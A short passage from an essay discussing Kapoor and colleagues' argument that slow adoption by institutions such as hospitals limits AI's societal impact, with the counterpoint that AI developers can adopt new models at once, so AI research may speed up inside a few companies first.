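Kapoor and colleagues' second argument doesn't depend on benchmarks. They expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit AI's effects on society more than AI's capabilities do. A hospital, for example, may need years to test, approve and adopt a system that already works. This argument is stronger for hospitals than for AI developers, which can adopt a new model on the day they finish training it. AI research could therefore speed up inside a few companies long before most other work changes.
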